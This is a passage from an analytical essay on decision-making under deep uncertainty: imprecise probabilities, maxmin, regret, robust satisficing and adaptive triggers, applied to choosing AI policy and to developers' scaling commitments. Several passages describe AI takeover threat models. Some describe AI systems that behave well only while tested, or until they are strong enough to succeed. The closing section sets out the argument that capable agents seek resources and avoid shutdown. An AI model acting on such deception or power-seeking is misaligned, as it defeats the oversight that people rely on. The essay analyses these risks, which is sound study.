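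Levi and others represent belief in such cases by a set of probability distributions, which Levi called a credal set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* compares the set to a committee whose members each hold a precise opinion. The lowest probability that any member gives an event is its lower probability, and the highest is its upper probability. For a credal set $\mathcal K$ and an event $A$,

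$$\underline P(A)=\min_{P\in\mathcal K}P(A),\qquad \overline P(A)=\max_{P\in\mathcal K}P(A).$$

For Ellsberg's urn, every member of the committee gives red a probability of 1/3, but members differ on how to divide the other 2/3 between black and white, and together they cover every possible split. Black and white therefore each have a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 2/3. "Black or white" has a lower probability of 2/3, even though the lower probabilities of black and white add up to 0. Each member's own probabilities still add up as usual.

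### Four rules applied to three policies

Suppose the evidence about alignment allows every value of $p$ from 0.05 to 0.5. Each policy then has a range of expected utilities. Because expected utility is linear in $p$, we can compare the policies using only their expected utilities at $p = 0.05$ and $p = 0.5$.

| Policy | Expected utility at $p=0.05$ | Expected utility at $p=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 95 | 50 |
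| Staged development | 82.75 | 62.5 |
| Halt | 50.5 | 55 |

Under maxmin expected utility, a person chooses the act whose lowest expected utility is highest:

$$\max_f\ \min_{P\in\mathcal K}EU_P(f).$$

The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave axioms for this rule in 1989. A government that follows it will choose staged development, because its minimum expected utility is 62.5, compared with 50.5 for a halt and 50 for proceeding. Maxmin also fits the usual choices at the urn, which are J over K and L over M. If a win counts as 1, the minimum expected utility is 1/3 for J, 0 for K, 2/3 for L and 1/3 for M.

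Judging every option by its worst case may seem too pessimistic. In 1951 the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a rule that gives the best case a weight of $h$ and the worst case a weight of $1-h$. Proceeding then scores $50+45h$ and staged development scores $62.5+20.25h$, so proceeding scores higher when $h$ is above about 0.51. Binmore argues in *A minimal extension of Bayesian decision theory* (2016) that only equal weights are rational under this rule. With equal weights, staged development scores 72.6 and proceeding scores 72.5, so the government would have almost no reason to prefer either.

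Hurwicz asked which plausible conditions would make a person consider only the best and worst cases. The blog post *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* simplifies his proof and notes that his conditions nearly contradict each other. Suppose nothing is known about the probabilities of three states. One ticket wins a prize in the first state only, and another wins it in the first and second. The tickets have the same best and worst cases, so Hurwicz's rule treats them as equally good, although the second is never worse and sometimes better. Maxmin has the same defect. The problem goes away if the evidence guarantees each state at least a small probability, because the second ticket then scores higher under both rules.

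The other two rules can leave several options open. *Sets of Probability Distributions and Independence* defines both:

- E-admissibility allows an act if it has the highest expected utility under at least one distribution in the credal set.
- Maximality allows an act unless some single alternative has a higher expected utility under every distribution in the set.

Here both rules permit a government to choose either proceeding or staged development, because proceeding is best when $p$ is below 0.27 and staged development is best above that. Both exclude a halt, which is worse than staged development at every value of $p$ that the evidence allows.

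E-admissibility and maximality can give different results for compromise policies. Suppose a lighter form of staged development is worth 93 if alignment is easy and 18 if it is hard. It is never the best policy, because proceeding beats it when $p$ is below 0.28 and full staged development beats it when $p$ is above 0.27. E-admissibility therefore excludes it. Maximality allows it, because it does better than proceeding at $p=0.5$ and better than full staged development at $p=0.05$, so neither beats it at every probability in the range.

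A small improvement to one option may not settle a choice that these rules leave open. If staged development became worth one unit more in both states, proceeding would still be better at $p=0.05$, so the government could still choose either. Someone who had been exactly indifferent between the two would now have to prefer staged development.

Maxmin is more decisive, but it can require giving up a lot of expected utility at one probability for a small gain at another. Suppose staged development were worth only 10 when alignment is hard, because the tests missed nearly all the dangerous systems. The lowest expected utilities would then be 47.5 for staged development, 50 for proceeding and 50.5 for a halt, so a government following maxmin would choose the halt. Compared with proceeding, the halt gains 5 units if $p$ is 0.5 and loses 44.5 if $p$ is 0.05.

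### When the worst case should decide

Economists call it Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, when people know the possible outcomes but not their probabilities. The philosopher John Rawls argued that it makes sense to focus on the worst case when the chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares little about gains beyond the minimum she can be sure of, and could hardly accept the worst outcomes of the other options. Stephen Gardiner, another philosopher, later based a precautionary principle on these three conditions and added that only realistic threats should count.

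Someone who thinks an AI takeover is a realistic threat can easily argue that AI meets the first and third conditions. The second is harder to meet, because removing every worst case from AI could mean losing large benefits to health, safety and income, and most people care about those. If people did care little about what they would lose, the rule would hardly be needed, since anyone would accept a trivial loss to avoid a catastrophe.

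It is more useful to compare how much a cautious option gives up with how much it improves the worst case. Compared with proceeding, staged development gives up 15 units if alignment is easy and gains 40 if it is hard. Moving from staged development to a halt gives up another 35 units if alignment is easy and gains only 20 if it is hard. Concern about the worst case therefore supports staged development over proceeding much more strongly than it supports a halt over staged development. A government can make this comparison without any probabilities, as long as it can put the outcomes on a common scale.

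No society could apply maxmin to every danger separately. If it faced twenty possible catastrophes of unknown probability, it might spend everything on preventing the first few and have nothing left to prevent a less severe harm that was very likely. Sometimes the evidence sets a lower limit on a catastrophe's probability, and a precaution that is worthwhile even at that limit can be justified without a special rule like maxmin.

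Maxmin is best justified when there is an opponent, as with the rigged deck. Nobody chooses whether alignment is hard, so this justification doesn't apply to the three policies. It does apply to designing safety tests for an AI system that may try to evade them, because such a system would look for the weakest test.

### Possibilities nobody has listed

A person's probabilities can also become imprecise because she discovers that her list of possibilities was incomplete. Binmore considers someone who has worked out consistent probabilities for a small world and is then surprised by an event she had never considered. At first she has only her old probabilities to guide her. Binmore sets the new event's lower probability (its inner measure) equal to the probability of the largest old event wholly inside it, and its upper probability (its outer measure) equal to that of the smallest old event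 that contains it.

In the urn, a person who starts with only "red" and "not red" cannot describe a white ball. The only original event inside "white" is the impossible one, so the lower probability of "white" is 0. The smallest original event that contains "white" is "not red", so the upper probability of "white" is 2/3.

The same method works for an analyst who gives "alignment is hard" a probability of 0.3. She then hears for the first time that AI systems might behave well only when they suspect a test. She decides that this could happen only if alignment is hard, so its probability must be between 0 and 0.3. A war over chip factories could happen whether alignment is hard or easy, so the method leaves its probability anywhere between 0 and 1.

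Binmore values a bet on such an event by averaging its upper and lower probabilities. An ordinary average makes a bet on white worth 1/3 of the prize. He finds a geometric mean more attractive, partly because it builds in some ambiguity aversion. But white's lower probability is 0, which makes the geometric mean 0 too, so a person who used it would pay nothing for a bet on white.

In *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, DiGiovanni (2025) applies imprecise probabilities to the value of the whole future. He starts with the hypotheses we can think of, such as a takeover by superintelligent AI with the wrong goals, and adds a catch-all for everything else. Each hypothesis covers very different futures. After a takeover, the AI might turn everything within reach into paperclips, or it might leave humans 1% of it. Suppose these outcomes are worth 0 and 10. If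 one distribution gives the paperclip outcome an 80% chance and another gives it 20%, a takeover has an expected value of 2 under the first and 8 under the second. Each strategy therefore has a set of expected values, and DiGiovanni calls one strategy better than another only if its expected value is higher under every distribution.

His main example is work on AI control, which tries to stop AI systems from doing harm even if their goals are bad. He considers futures permanently shaped by rogue AIs, benevolent humans or malevolent humans, plus the catch-all. Suppose the work lowers the probability of the rogue future by 2 percentage points and raises the probability of the benevolent future by 1 point, with most of the remaining point going to the catch-all. If the rogue future is worth 0.7 and the benevolent future is worth 2, the work adds 0.0058 to the expected value of the future. If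 the benevolent future is worth only 0.2, the work subtracts 0.0122.

Side effects can also make the work harmful. In another of his cases, the work lowers the chance of the rogue future by 0.2 percentage points. It adds 0.0010 if all of that probability goes to benevolent humans, but subtracts 0.0003 if they get only a fifth and the rest goes to a catch-all with a slightly negative value.

DiGiovanni says he pulled these numbers "out of thin air", because he thinks nobody has grounds for narrower ranges. The hypotheses we know about are a poor guide to the catch-all, since we may be more likely to notice the ones that interest us or make our plans look good. He concludes that people who want to do the most good for everyone, everywhere and at all times, should suspend judgment about which strategy is better.

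Philosophers call this predicament "cluelessness". Hilary Greaves distinguishes simple cases from complex ones. In simple cases, an act's unforeseeable effects are as likely to be good as bad. In complex cases, there are particular reasons to expect good effects and particular reasons to expect bad ones, and nobody knows how to weigh them. Andreas Mogensen argues that many priorities of the effective altruism movement are hard to defend if we face this kind of uncertainty and follow the maximality rule.

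Greaves and William MacAskill doubt that the imprecision is great enough to undermine the case for work on AI risk. In a passage DiGiovanni quotes, they write that no reasonable credal set includes a distribution on which such work saves only 0.001 lives per \$100, or one life per \$100,000. He replies that they underestimate how badly the work could backfire.

The disagreement is about how wide the ranges should be. In his first example, the work takes probability from the rogue future, but only half of it goes to the benevolent future and nearly all the rest goes to a catch-all worth nothing. The work therefore does harm whenever the benevolent future is worth less than about twice as much as the rogue one. Someone who thinks a rogue future would be almost worthless can reject that result. The second negative result is harder to dismiss, because a modest side effect makes the work harmful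 even though the benevolent future is worth six times as much as the rogue one. But his conclusion covers only the impartial good. A government that wants to protect its own citizens over the next ten years, as in Shulman and Thornley's calculation, faces far fewer unknowns and may still have a clear reason to act.

A strategy that is better than doing nothing under every distribution may still not be the one to choose. Suppose A is such a strategy, and strategy B is better than A under some distributions and worse under others. Suppose B is also better than doing nothing under some distributions and worse under others. The rule then excludes doing nothing but gives no reason to choose A over B.

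### Two bets that nobody should refuse

One can also resist this conclusion by denying that imprecise credences can be rational. *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, rejects the argument from unawareness on this ground, relying on Elga's paper of the same title.

Elga imagines that someone offers you two bets on rain, one straight after the other. Bet A loses \$10 if it rains and wins \$15 if it doesn't. Bet B wins \$15 if it rains and loses \$10 if it doesn't. Accepting both guarantees a profit of \$5, so refusing both is a mistake, whatever you believe about the weather. Nobody with a precise credence would refuse both, because bet A is attractive when the probability of rain is below 60% and bet B is attractive when it is above 40%. But if your credal set runs from 10% to 80%, each bet has a negative expected value under some distributions.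 E-admissibility and maximality let you refuse either bet when you consider it alone, so you could refuse both.

You could avoid this by betting as if the probability were 45%, the midpoint of the range. A ticket that pays \$100 if it rains would then be worth exactly \$45 to you. Elga finds an exact price as strange as an exact probability, because the evidence is supposed to be too unspecific to support either.

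Elga also rejects three ways of making your second choice depend on your first. Refusing bet A could make you more confident of rain, but then you would have changed your mind without new evidence. You could instead plan to accept bet B, or hold that a sequence of choices can be irrational even though each choice is permissible. Against both, he compares someone who has just refused bet A with someone who was only ever offered bet B. If they have the same beliefs and care only about money, bet B offers them the same thing, so he thinks the same choices must be open to both.

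A commenter on the forum post suggests accepting bet A, which seems the best reply. You then cannot end up refusing both bets, and you don't need to change your beliefs or stick to a plan. Bet A is optional if it is offered alone, but not if you know that bet B is coming. This follows Savage's "look before you leap" principle, which is to compare complete plans. Accepting both bets is better than refusing both in every state, so all four rules exclude the plan of refusing both. *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (Bradley and Steele, 2014) also argues that a person with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of decisions.

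Someone who uses maxmin and looks ahead will accept both bets. If she refuses bet A, she will also refuse bet B, because its lowest expected value is −\$7.50, and end up with nothing. If she accepts bet A, she will also accept bet B to secure the \$5. *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (Elga 2012) lists a passage about a rule of this kind among the original paper's errors.

Some series of choices may have no safe first step. A person with imprecise credences might then have to stick to a plan that she would later be free to abandon, which is a disadvantage.

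### Evidence that makes beliefs less precise

New evidence can widen a range of probabilities instead of narrowing it, which theorists call dilation. Suppose an urn contains only black and white balls, and the proportion of black, $b$, could be anything from 0 to 1. A friend draws a ball and tosses a fair coin where you can't see them. You give heads a probability of exactly 1/2. She then tells you truthfully that the coin and the ball "match", which means either heads and black or tails and white. By Bayes' rule,

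$$P(\text{heads}\mid\text{match})=\frac{\tfrac12 b}{\tfrac12 b+\tfrac12(1-b)}=b.$$

Your probability for heads now runs from 0 to 1. If she had told you they didn't match, it would be $1-b$, which also runs from 0 to 1. So you know in advance that your belief about the coin will become completely imprecise, whatever she says.

This can make you refuse free information. Suppose you can win \$15 if the coin landed heads and lose \$10 if it landed tails. Before your friend speaks, the bet has an expected value of \$2.50. After either report, the bet's lowest expected value is −\$10, so under maxmin you would refuse it and get nothing. You would rather bet before hearing the report, and would pay up to \$2.50 not to hear it. Good's theorem about free evidence assumes precise credences, so it doesn't apply here.

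Bradley's doctoral thesis defends imprecise probabilities against the problem of dilation. The widening is less strange than it looks. Once you learn from the report that the coin and the ball match, asking whether the coin landed heads is the same as asking whether the ball is black, and you never had a precise probability for that. Each member of the committee has updated correctly, and their old disagreement about the ball now extends to the coin.

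Refusing free information is harder to defend, but you can avoid it by choosing a plan beforehand. A plan to accept the bet whatever your friend says is worth \$2.50 under every distribution. You lose out only if you reconsider after the report. This solution suits Savage's idealized person, who chooses whole plans, better than it suits a government that can't bind its successors.

### Where the range begins and ends

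Someone who can't justify $p=0.2$ may find it just as hard to justify a range from exactly 0.05 to exactly 0.5. Elga mentions a suggestion that the limits could be vague too. DiGiovanni accepts that his ranges are arbitrary and calls them the least bad way to describe a vague state of mind. He asks why the arbitrariness of a range would lead anyone to make a more arbitrary guess, such as a single number.

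This is a good reply to people who prefer a single number, but a government still has to check whether the limits affect its decision. In the original example, if the lower limit stays at 0.05, maxmin recommends staged development for any upper limit between 0.28 and 0.76, so the government doesn't need to settle whether the upper limit should be 0.5 or 0.6.

The recommendation is much more sensitive in the version where staged development is worth only 10 if alignment is hard. Lowering the upper limit from 0.5 to 0.49 raises the lowest score for proceeding from 50 to 51. A halt still scores 50.5, so the recommendation changes from halting AI development to going ahead at full speed. A recommendation based on a precise credence can be just as sensitive. In the original example, raising $p$ from 0.27 to 0.28 changes the best policy from proceeding to staged development. When a recommendation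 depends on a difference of one percentage point, the government should look for a policy that does reasonably well on both sides of the threshold.

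## Choosing policies that hold up across many possible futures

Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND, an American research organization, developed robust decision-making, a method for choosing policies when nobody can agree on the probabilities. Analysts start with the options, simulate how each would turn out in thousands or even millions of futures, and look for the futures in which it goes wrong. In an ordinary policy analysis, they would predict the future first and then rank the options.

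### Finding out where a policy fails

RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* describes a cycle of four steps:

1. Decision makers and analysts list the policies they could choose, the uncertainties that matter and the measures of success, and connect them in a model.
2. They run the model for each policy under many combinations of assumptions.
3. They use statistics and computer graphics to pick out clusters of futures in which a policy does badly, and to see what those futures have in common.
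4. They weigh the trade-offs between policies. If no policy is good enough, they design a better one and start again.

Analysts used the method to look for weaknesses in Sacramento's 2016 regional transport plan, which had to improve mobility and equity while meeting strict limits on greenhouse gases.

The three-policy example from earlier sections shows the cycle on a small scale. Staged development was worth 85 if alignment is easy and 40 if it is hard. The second value depends on the share of dangerous systems that the safety tests catch, so let it be 80 times that share. Combining easy and hard alignment with ten catch rates, from 10% to 100%, gives 20 futures. Suppose the government counts any result of at least 55 as a success.

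| Policy | Failures | What the failures have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 10 of 20 | Alignment is hard |
| Staged development | 6 of 20 | Alignment is hard and the tests catch 60% or less |
| Halt | 10 of 20 | Alignment is easy |

Based on the last column, the policy could be revised so that auditors plant dangerous systems to measure the catch rate, and the government pauses development whenever the rate is below 70% and resumes once it reaches 80%. If a pause lowers a policy's value by 5 units, the revised policy is worth 80 in the easy futures where it pauses and 59 in the hard ones, so it succeeds in all 20. But this assumes that pausing leads to better tests. If the tests never improve, the pause becomes a late halt, which might be worth only 45 if alignment is easy. In the next round, the analysts should treat progress in testing as another uncertainty.

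The method suits problems in which people know what could happen but not how likely it is. It helps less with unforeseen states, because a computer can vary only what somebody has put in the model. Searching for failures may still prompt people to think of possibilities they had missed.

*Rebooting AI Governance*, a LessWrong essay, proposes using such methods for AI policy but does not present a completed study. It does so partly because a policy's results depend on people and institutions as well as on technology. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, argues that these methods can repair the broken conversation among experts, decision makers and the public. That may be their best use in AI policy, since people whose estimates of the probability of AI takeover differ by a factor of a hundred could still agree on the conditions under which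 a policy fails.

### Regret

Analysts who use robust decision-making often score a policy by its regret, which is the gap between what it yields in a state and the best that any available policy would have yielded there. For an act $f$ and a state $s$,

$$R(f,s)=\max_g u(g(s))-u(f(s)).$$

Savage suggested in 1951 that a person without probabilities might choose the act whose largest regret is smallest, a rule now known as minimax regret. An act's regret is how far its result falls short of the best possible result in the same situation. In the original three-policy table, the best possible result is 100 if alignment is easy and 60 if it is hard. The largest regret is 60 for proceeding, 20 for staged development and 50 for a halt, so staged development is the choice under this rule.

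Plain maximin, which compares only the worst results, picks the halt. Its worst result is 50, compared with 40 for staged development and 0 for proceeding. (Maxmin over a credal set favoured staged development earlier because the evidence capped the probability that alignment is hard. Plain maximin has no such cap.)

Now suppose someone points out a state the government overlooked, in which a rival country takes the lead in AI. Proceeding is worth 60 in this state, staged development 30 and a halt 5. The table shows each utility with the regret in brackets.

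| Policy | Alignment is easy | Alignment is hard | Rival takes the lead | Lowest utility | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 100 (0) | 0 (60) | 60 (0) | 0 | 60 |
| Staged development | 85 (15) | 40 (20) | 30 (30) | 30 | 30 |
| Halt | 50 (50) | 60 (0) | 5 (55) | 5 | 55 |

The new state changes maximin's recommendation from the halt to staged development, whatever the state's probability, because maximin ignores probabilities. Under expected utility theory, a state with a probability of one in a million would hardly affect the choice. A government that uses maximin because it distrusts its probabilities therefore has to rely even more on its list of states.

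Under minimax regret, staged development is still the best choice here, but adding a policy to the list can change that. We can return to the two original states and add a government takeover of all AI research, worth 30 if alignment is easy and 95 if it is hard. The largest regret is now 95 for proceeding, 55 for staged development, 50 for a halt and 70 for the new policy. The government would switch from staged development to a halt because the list now includes a policy it rejects. Some people find this absurd. One can reply that the new policy shows how much better the government could have done, but this reply is weak if nobody could have carried out the policy.

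### Good enough in as many futures as possible

In the simulated example, a policy succeeded if it met a fixed standard. Decision theorists use the term "robust satisficing" for choosing the policy that meets such a standard across the widest range of circumstances. In *What Makes A Good Decision*, Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011) defend it as a norm of rational choice. They think people who try to maximize utility without knowing the probabilities may be deceiving themselves, and would do better to decide what outcome is good enough and make it as secure as possible.

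Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough*, assess robust satisficing as a norm for long-term policy and discuss two challenges to it. One is that it may implicitly depend on probabilities. Counting the futures in which a policy succeeds amounts to treating them all as equally likely, and the count depends on how the analyst divides them up. In the example, the catch rate makes no difference if alignment is easy, so an analyst could reasonably merge the ten easy futures into one. Staged development then fails in 6 of the 11 futures and a halt in only 1, so the halt becomes the most robust policy just because the futures were grouped differently.

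Analysts can compare policies without counting futures by calling one policy more robust than another only if it succeeds in every future where the other does and in some where the other fails. By this test, staged development is more robust than proceeding, because both succeed if alignment is easy, but only staged development can succeed if alignment is hard. The test cannot settle the main choice, between staged development and a halt, because each succeeds in some futures where the other fails. The permissive rules for credal sets also leave this choice open.

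The other challenge is to explain why anyone should settle for a "good enough" policy when they could look for the best one and still give weight to robustness. The choice of standard can determine which policy is chosen. If the government lowered it from 55 to 50, a halt would meet it in every future. Engineers can often justify a standard by pointing to a physical limit, such as the height of a flood wall. The government can't use avoiding a takeover as a similar limit, because no policy guarantees it. It would have to say what probability of takeover is acceptable, and would again need to estimate probabilities.

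Mogensen and Thorstad also look for support in voting theory. If we think of each future as a voter who approves every policy that does well enough there, the rule is to choose the policy with the most approvals. The analogy makes the rule more appealing, but it doesn't settle how many futures to include.

### When a simple rule beats an optimal one

Finance provides good evidence that aiming for the best result can backfire. An investor can use Harry Markowitz's theory of portfolio choice to find the best trade-off between expected return and risk. For 25 assets, this requires 350 inputs: 25 expected returns, 25 variances and 300 covariances. Dividing the money equally among the assets requires none of these inputs.

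DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, compared this equal-weight rule with 14 optimizing models on seven sets of market data. No model did consistently better than equal weights on return relative to risk, the value of the portfolio to a cautious investor or the amount of trading required. Investors commonly use five or ten years of data, but the paper calculated that the standard optimizing model would need about 250 years of monthly data to outperform the equal-weight rule with 25 assets, and about 500 years with 50.

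A rough calculation shows why the optimizer needs so much data. Suppose a fund's annual return has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. If we estimate the fund's true expected return by its average return over $T$ years, the expected squared error is $400/T$, which is 80 after five years. If the fund's true expected return differs from that of the other funds by 3 points, an investor who ignores the data and treats all the funds alike has a squared error of only 9. The average becomes the more accurate estimate after about 45 years. An optimizer also makes the errors more costly, because it tends to put the most money into the funds whose returns it has overestimated.

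Brighton and Gigerenzer (2012), in *Are Rational Actor Models "Rational" Outside Small Worlds?*, generalize from this kind of result. A rule that ignores information is more biased than a flexible model, but its estimates vary less from one sample to another because it fits less of the noise in the data. With little data, the flexible model's extra variance can cause more error than its lower bias prevents. In a small world, where the probabilities are known, ignoring free information can never help. They argue that a model that is optimal there may be a poor standard of rationality elsewhere.

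*In Defense of Optimization* (Kritzman, Page and Turkington, 2010) replies that the fault lies with the inputs. Studies that favour equal weights usually estimate expected returns from short, recent samples, which can produce absurd forecasts. When Kritzman and his coauthors used longer samples, or plausible assumptions that required no forecasting skill, the optimized portfolios usually did better than equally weighted ones. Both sides could be right, since optimizing with bad estimates is worse than not optimizing, but an investor with a sensible way to restrain the estimates can gain by optimizing.

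The comparison with AI policy supports some scepticism about detailed calculations. When Jones's model recommends spending exactly 15.8% of GDP on reducing AI risk, the answer depends on inputs that nobody can estimate well, much like the returns on 25 funds. But finance differs from AI policy in ways that matter:

- Investors can test a rule on later data and see whether it works. Nobody can compare AI policies over hundreds of past transitions to superintelligence.
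- An investor who owns a little of everything has limited the damage from any one mistake. A country can't divide itself into thirds that proceed, develop in stages and halt.
- A bad year in the market usually leaves something to invest the next year.

Equal weights make the most sense for decisions that resemble a portfolio, such as dividing research money among several approaches to alignment when nobody knows which will work. The finance results don't show which simple rule to use for the larger choice.

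### Plans that wait for a trigger

A policy can also do well in many futures by changing along the way. Planners who protect a city from flooding may install pumps now and put off expensive changes in land use until the pumps are no longer enough. They decide beforehand what they will measure, what reading will make them act and what they will then do. Such an adaptive plan borrows from both of Savage's proverbs, because the planners prepare the next few steps in advance but don't take them until they need to.

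AI developers make similar plans with capability thresholds. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, sets a threshold for automated AI research in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which explains how it manages catastrophic risks. Models meet the threshold if they could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if the company observes or expects AI progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to the research, and automation plausibly explains much of the doubling. For example, if more computing power and better algorithms normally multiply a developer's effective resources by 9 in a year, doubling the pace would multiply them by 81 in a year, as much as two ordinary years would.

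On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met this threshold. According to the filing, as quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), the company based the decision on expectations about future models and the overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". An earlier version had warned that the company might notice a large acceleration only after it had happened, and a later one added that this had already occurred.

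The measurements were too imprecise to show whether the acceleration was above or below a factor of 2. In August, Anthropic had reported that it was below. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined the evidence with access to private data, and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the company had plausibly crossed the threshold by mid-July. According to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private figures, but most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not yet been crossed. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's broader estimate had capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3.

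Counting expected progress lets a developer act before the evidence is complete, which is sensible when measurements lag behind events. But an adaptive plan is meant to reduce the need for forecasts, and this trigger depends on them. The trigger is also hard for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

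The planned response matters as much as the trigger. Once it crosses the threshold, Anthropic plans to pursue ambitious security research, keep and analyse records of all critical AI development, test its models' alignment systematically and publish its findings, but it does not promise to stop. Anthropic recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, including a strong argument that AI models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. It won't commit to following them unilaterally, because if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. This worry is reasonable, but it leaves a trigger that guarantees more safety work without guaranteeing slower development.

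Other proposals connect the trigger to a limit. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that each developer adopt a series of limits and cross each one only after reaching a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. One of his measures is pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text before its later training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea but warns that loss has drawbacks as a basis for limits. Pretraining loss is not affected by reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to write code and solve science problems, so a developer could make a model much more capable without getting any closer to the limit.

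A pause that depends on safeguards has already happened on a small scale. In November 2026, Anthropic delayed a new model by six weeks and restricted employees' use of it while improving protections against misuse and unauthorized actions, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could last longer if progress was unsatisfactory by January. This shows that a developer will sometimes accept the disadvantages of waiting, but it is weaker evidence about what developers would do if the wait were a year and their rivals kept going.

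### When the warning comes too late

Waiting for a trigger works only if there is time to act after it. Suppose the government lets developers proceed and plans to halt them at the first clear sign that alignment is hard. Suppose also that the plan is worth 95 if alignment is easy, after subtracting 5 for monitoring. If alignment is hard, the plan is worth 55 when the sign comes in time and 0 when it doesn't. With an even chance that alignment is hard, the plan has a higher expected utility than staged development only if the chance of a timely sign is above about 55%.

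Planners can prepare for the largest floods by measuring rising water levels and learning from the smaller floods that come first. They might get no such practice before an AI takeover. An AI system that understood its situation could behave well until it was strong enough to succeed, so the first unmistakable sign might be the takeover itself, and no one could use the lesson after an irreversible loss.

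Faster progress also shortens the time between the trigger and the danger. If a developer takes three months to detect that the pace of progress has doubled and another six to build safeguards, AI will advance in those nine months by as much as it used to in eighteen. The developer would therefore have to set the trigger at least eighteen months' worth of ordinary progress before the danger point. Nobody knows where that point is, so a cautious developer would set the trigger even earlier and accept some false alarms.

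Competition can also remove the time for alignment research. In the LessWrong post *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) describes Anthropic's apparent plan as racing to the most capable AI it can control, then using its lead to pause for this research. CA23 expects the lead to be less than a month, which leaves little time unless other developers stop too.

These problems are reasons to slow down before a clear warning, but they don't make an immediate halt the obvious choice. A halt keeps open the option of building AI later, unless a rival builds it first. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects stopping as infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might get ahead, the benefits are large and he believes safe AI is possible. He wants legislation instead, including limits on how fast AI systems can improve their successors. His company profits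 from continued development, but the table's example of an overlooked rival shows that his first reason can change which policy is best.

### Preparing to absorb the damage

A society can make itself better able to withstand AI disasters instead of trying to predict them. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call such resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and want to make it central. They regard AI as transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the slow adaptation of people and organizations will limit the pace of change more than AI's capabilities will. They also expect highly capable models to be widely available, so they doubt that aligning models and restricting access to them can be enough.

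The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* gives evidence that adoption is slow where mistakes are dangerous. A tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in its developer's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Such failures make organizations cautious, which gives society time to discover problems. Another essay from the institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, responds to a critic who thinks that AI can quickly become dangerous in many new areas and that governments may need to restrict what companies release. The essay stresses the downsides of such restrictions and proposes ways to improve resilience without them.

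Resilience is a good candidate for a robust policy. A hospital that can keep working without its computers is better off whether an attack comes from a criminal, a foreign government or an AI system acting on its own, so it doesn't need to know which is most likely before paying for backups.

People who expect a takeover soon think this solves the wrong problem. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic had already crossed its acceleration threshold and notes that a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Mowshowitz sees no clear bottleneck and thinks such rapid progress would probably go very badly. If they are right, slow institutions would have no time to adapt. Hospitals with good backups can recover from a cyberattack, but a society that permanently loses control to AI systems cannot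 recover. Slow adoption elsewhere might not help either, because developers can use a new model for AI research on the day they finish training it.

Kapoor and colleagues respond to such forecasts by arguing that AI has improved rapidly on tasks whose results are easy to check, but much less on open-ended ones. In their first tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected research papers written by AI agents. METR's estimate of a doubled pace is compatible with this finding because it mostly concerns well-specified tasks. The test results may soon be out of date, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the tests regularly with better models. AI could also greatly speed up research by doing the checkable parts while people choose the problems.

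Whether money is better spent on resilience or on slowing AI development depends partly on the probability of takeover. Suppose the expected loss from recoverable AI disasters is 20 units, and resilience would halve it, a reduction of 10. Suppose spending the same money on slowing development would halve the probability $p$ of a takeover that would cause a loss of 100 units, reducing the expected loss by $50p$. Slowing development is then the better investment if $p$ is above 20%. The superforecasters think it is below that, but Christiano thinks it is above 20% over three years unless AI companies take proactive steps. A government that can't decide between these forecasts has good reason to fund both resilience and slowing down, especially since slowing down gives institutions more time to become resilient. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing the pace of change can provide valuable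 time, though they object to preserving the status quo as a goal in itself.

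## Judging whether an advanced AI agent must maximize expected utility

Some people who expect an AI takeover also use expected utility theory to predict how an advanced AI agent would behave. The best-known version of this prediction comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro and from Yudkowsky. It has four steps:

1. An agent with inconsistent preferences will sometimes make choices that leave it worse off by its own standards.
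2. A capable agent will lose these inconsistencies, because it will correct them itself or because training will penalize the losses they cause.
3. An agent without such inconsistencies acts as if it maximizes expected utility.
4. Under most utility functions, an agent does better if it has more resources and nobody shuts it down.

The first three steps form a coherence argument, and the fourth is instrumental convergence. If all four are right, we should expect an advanced agent to seek power even if we know nothing about its goals. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making*, Naudé (2023) quotes Omohundro's belief that self-improving systems would "discover and eliminate their own irrationalities in ways that humans cannot".

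### A money pump

Inconsistent preferences can cost an agent money. For example, an AI agent that rents servers for a company might compare two servers at a time and prefer the one that is better in at least two of three respects.

| | Speed | Memory | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server A | best | middle | worst |
| Server B | middle | worst | best |
| Server C | worst | best | middle |

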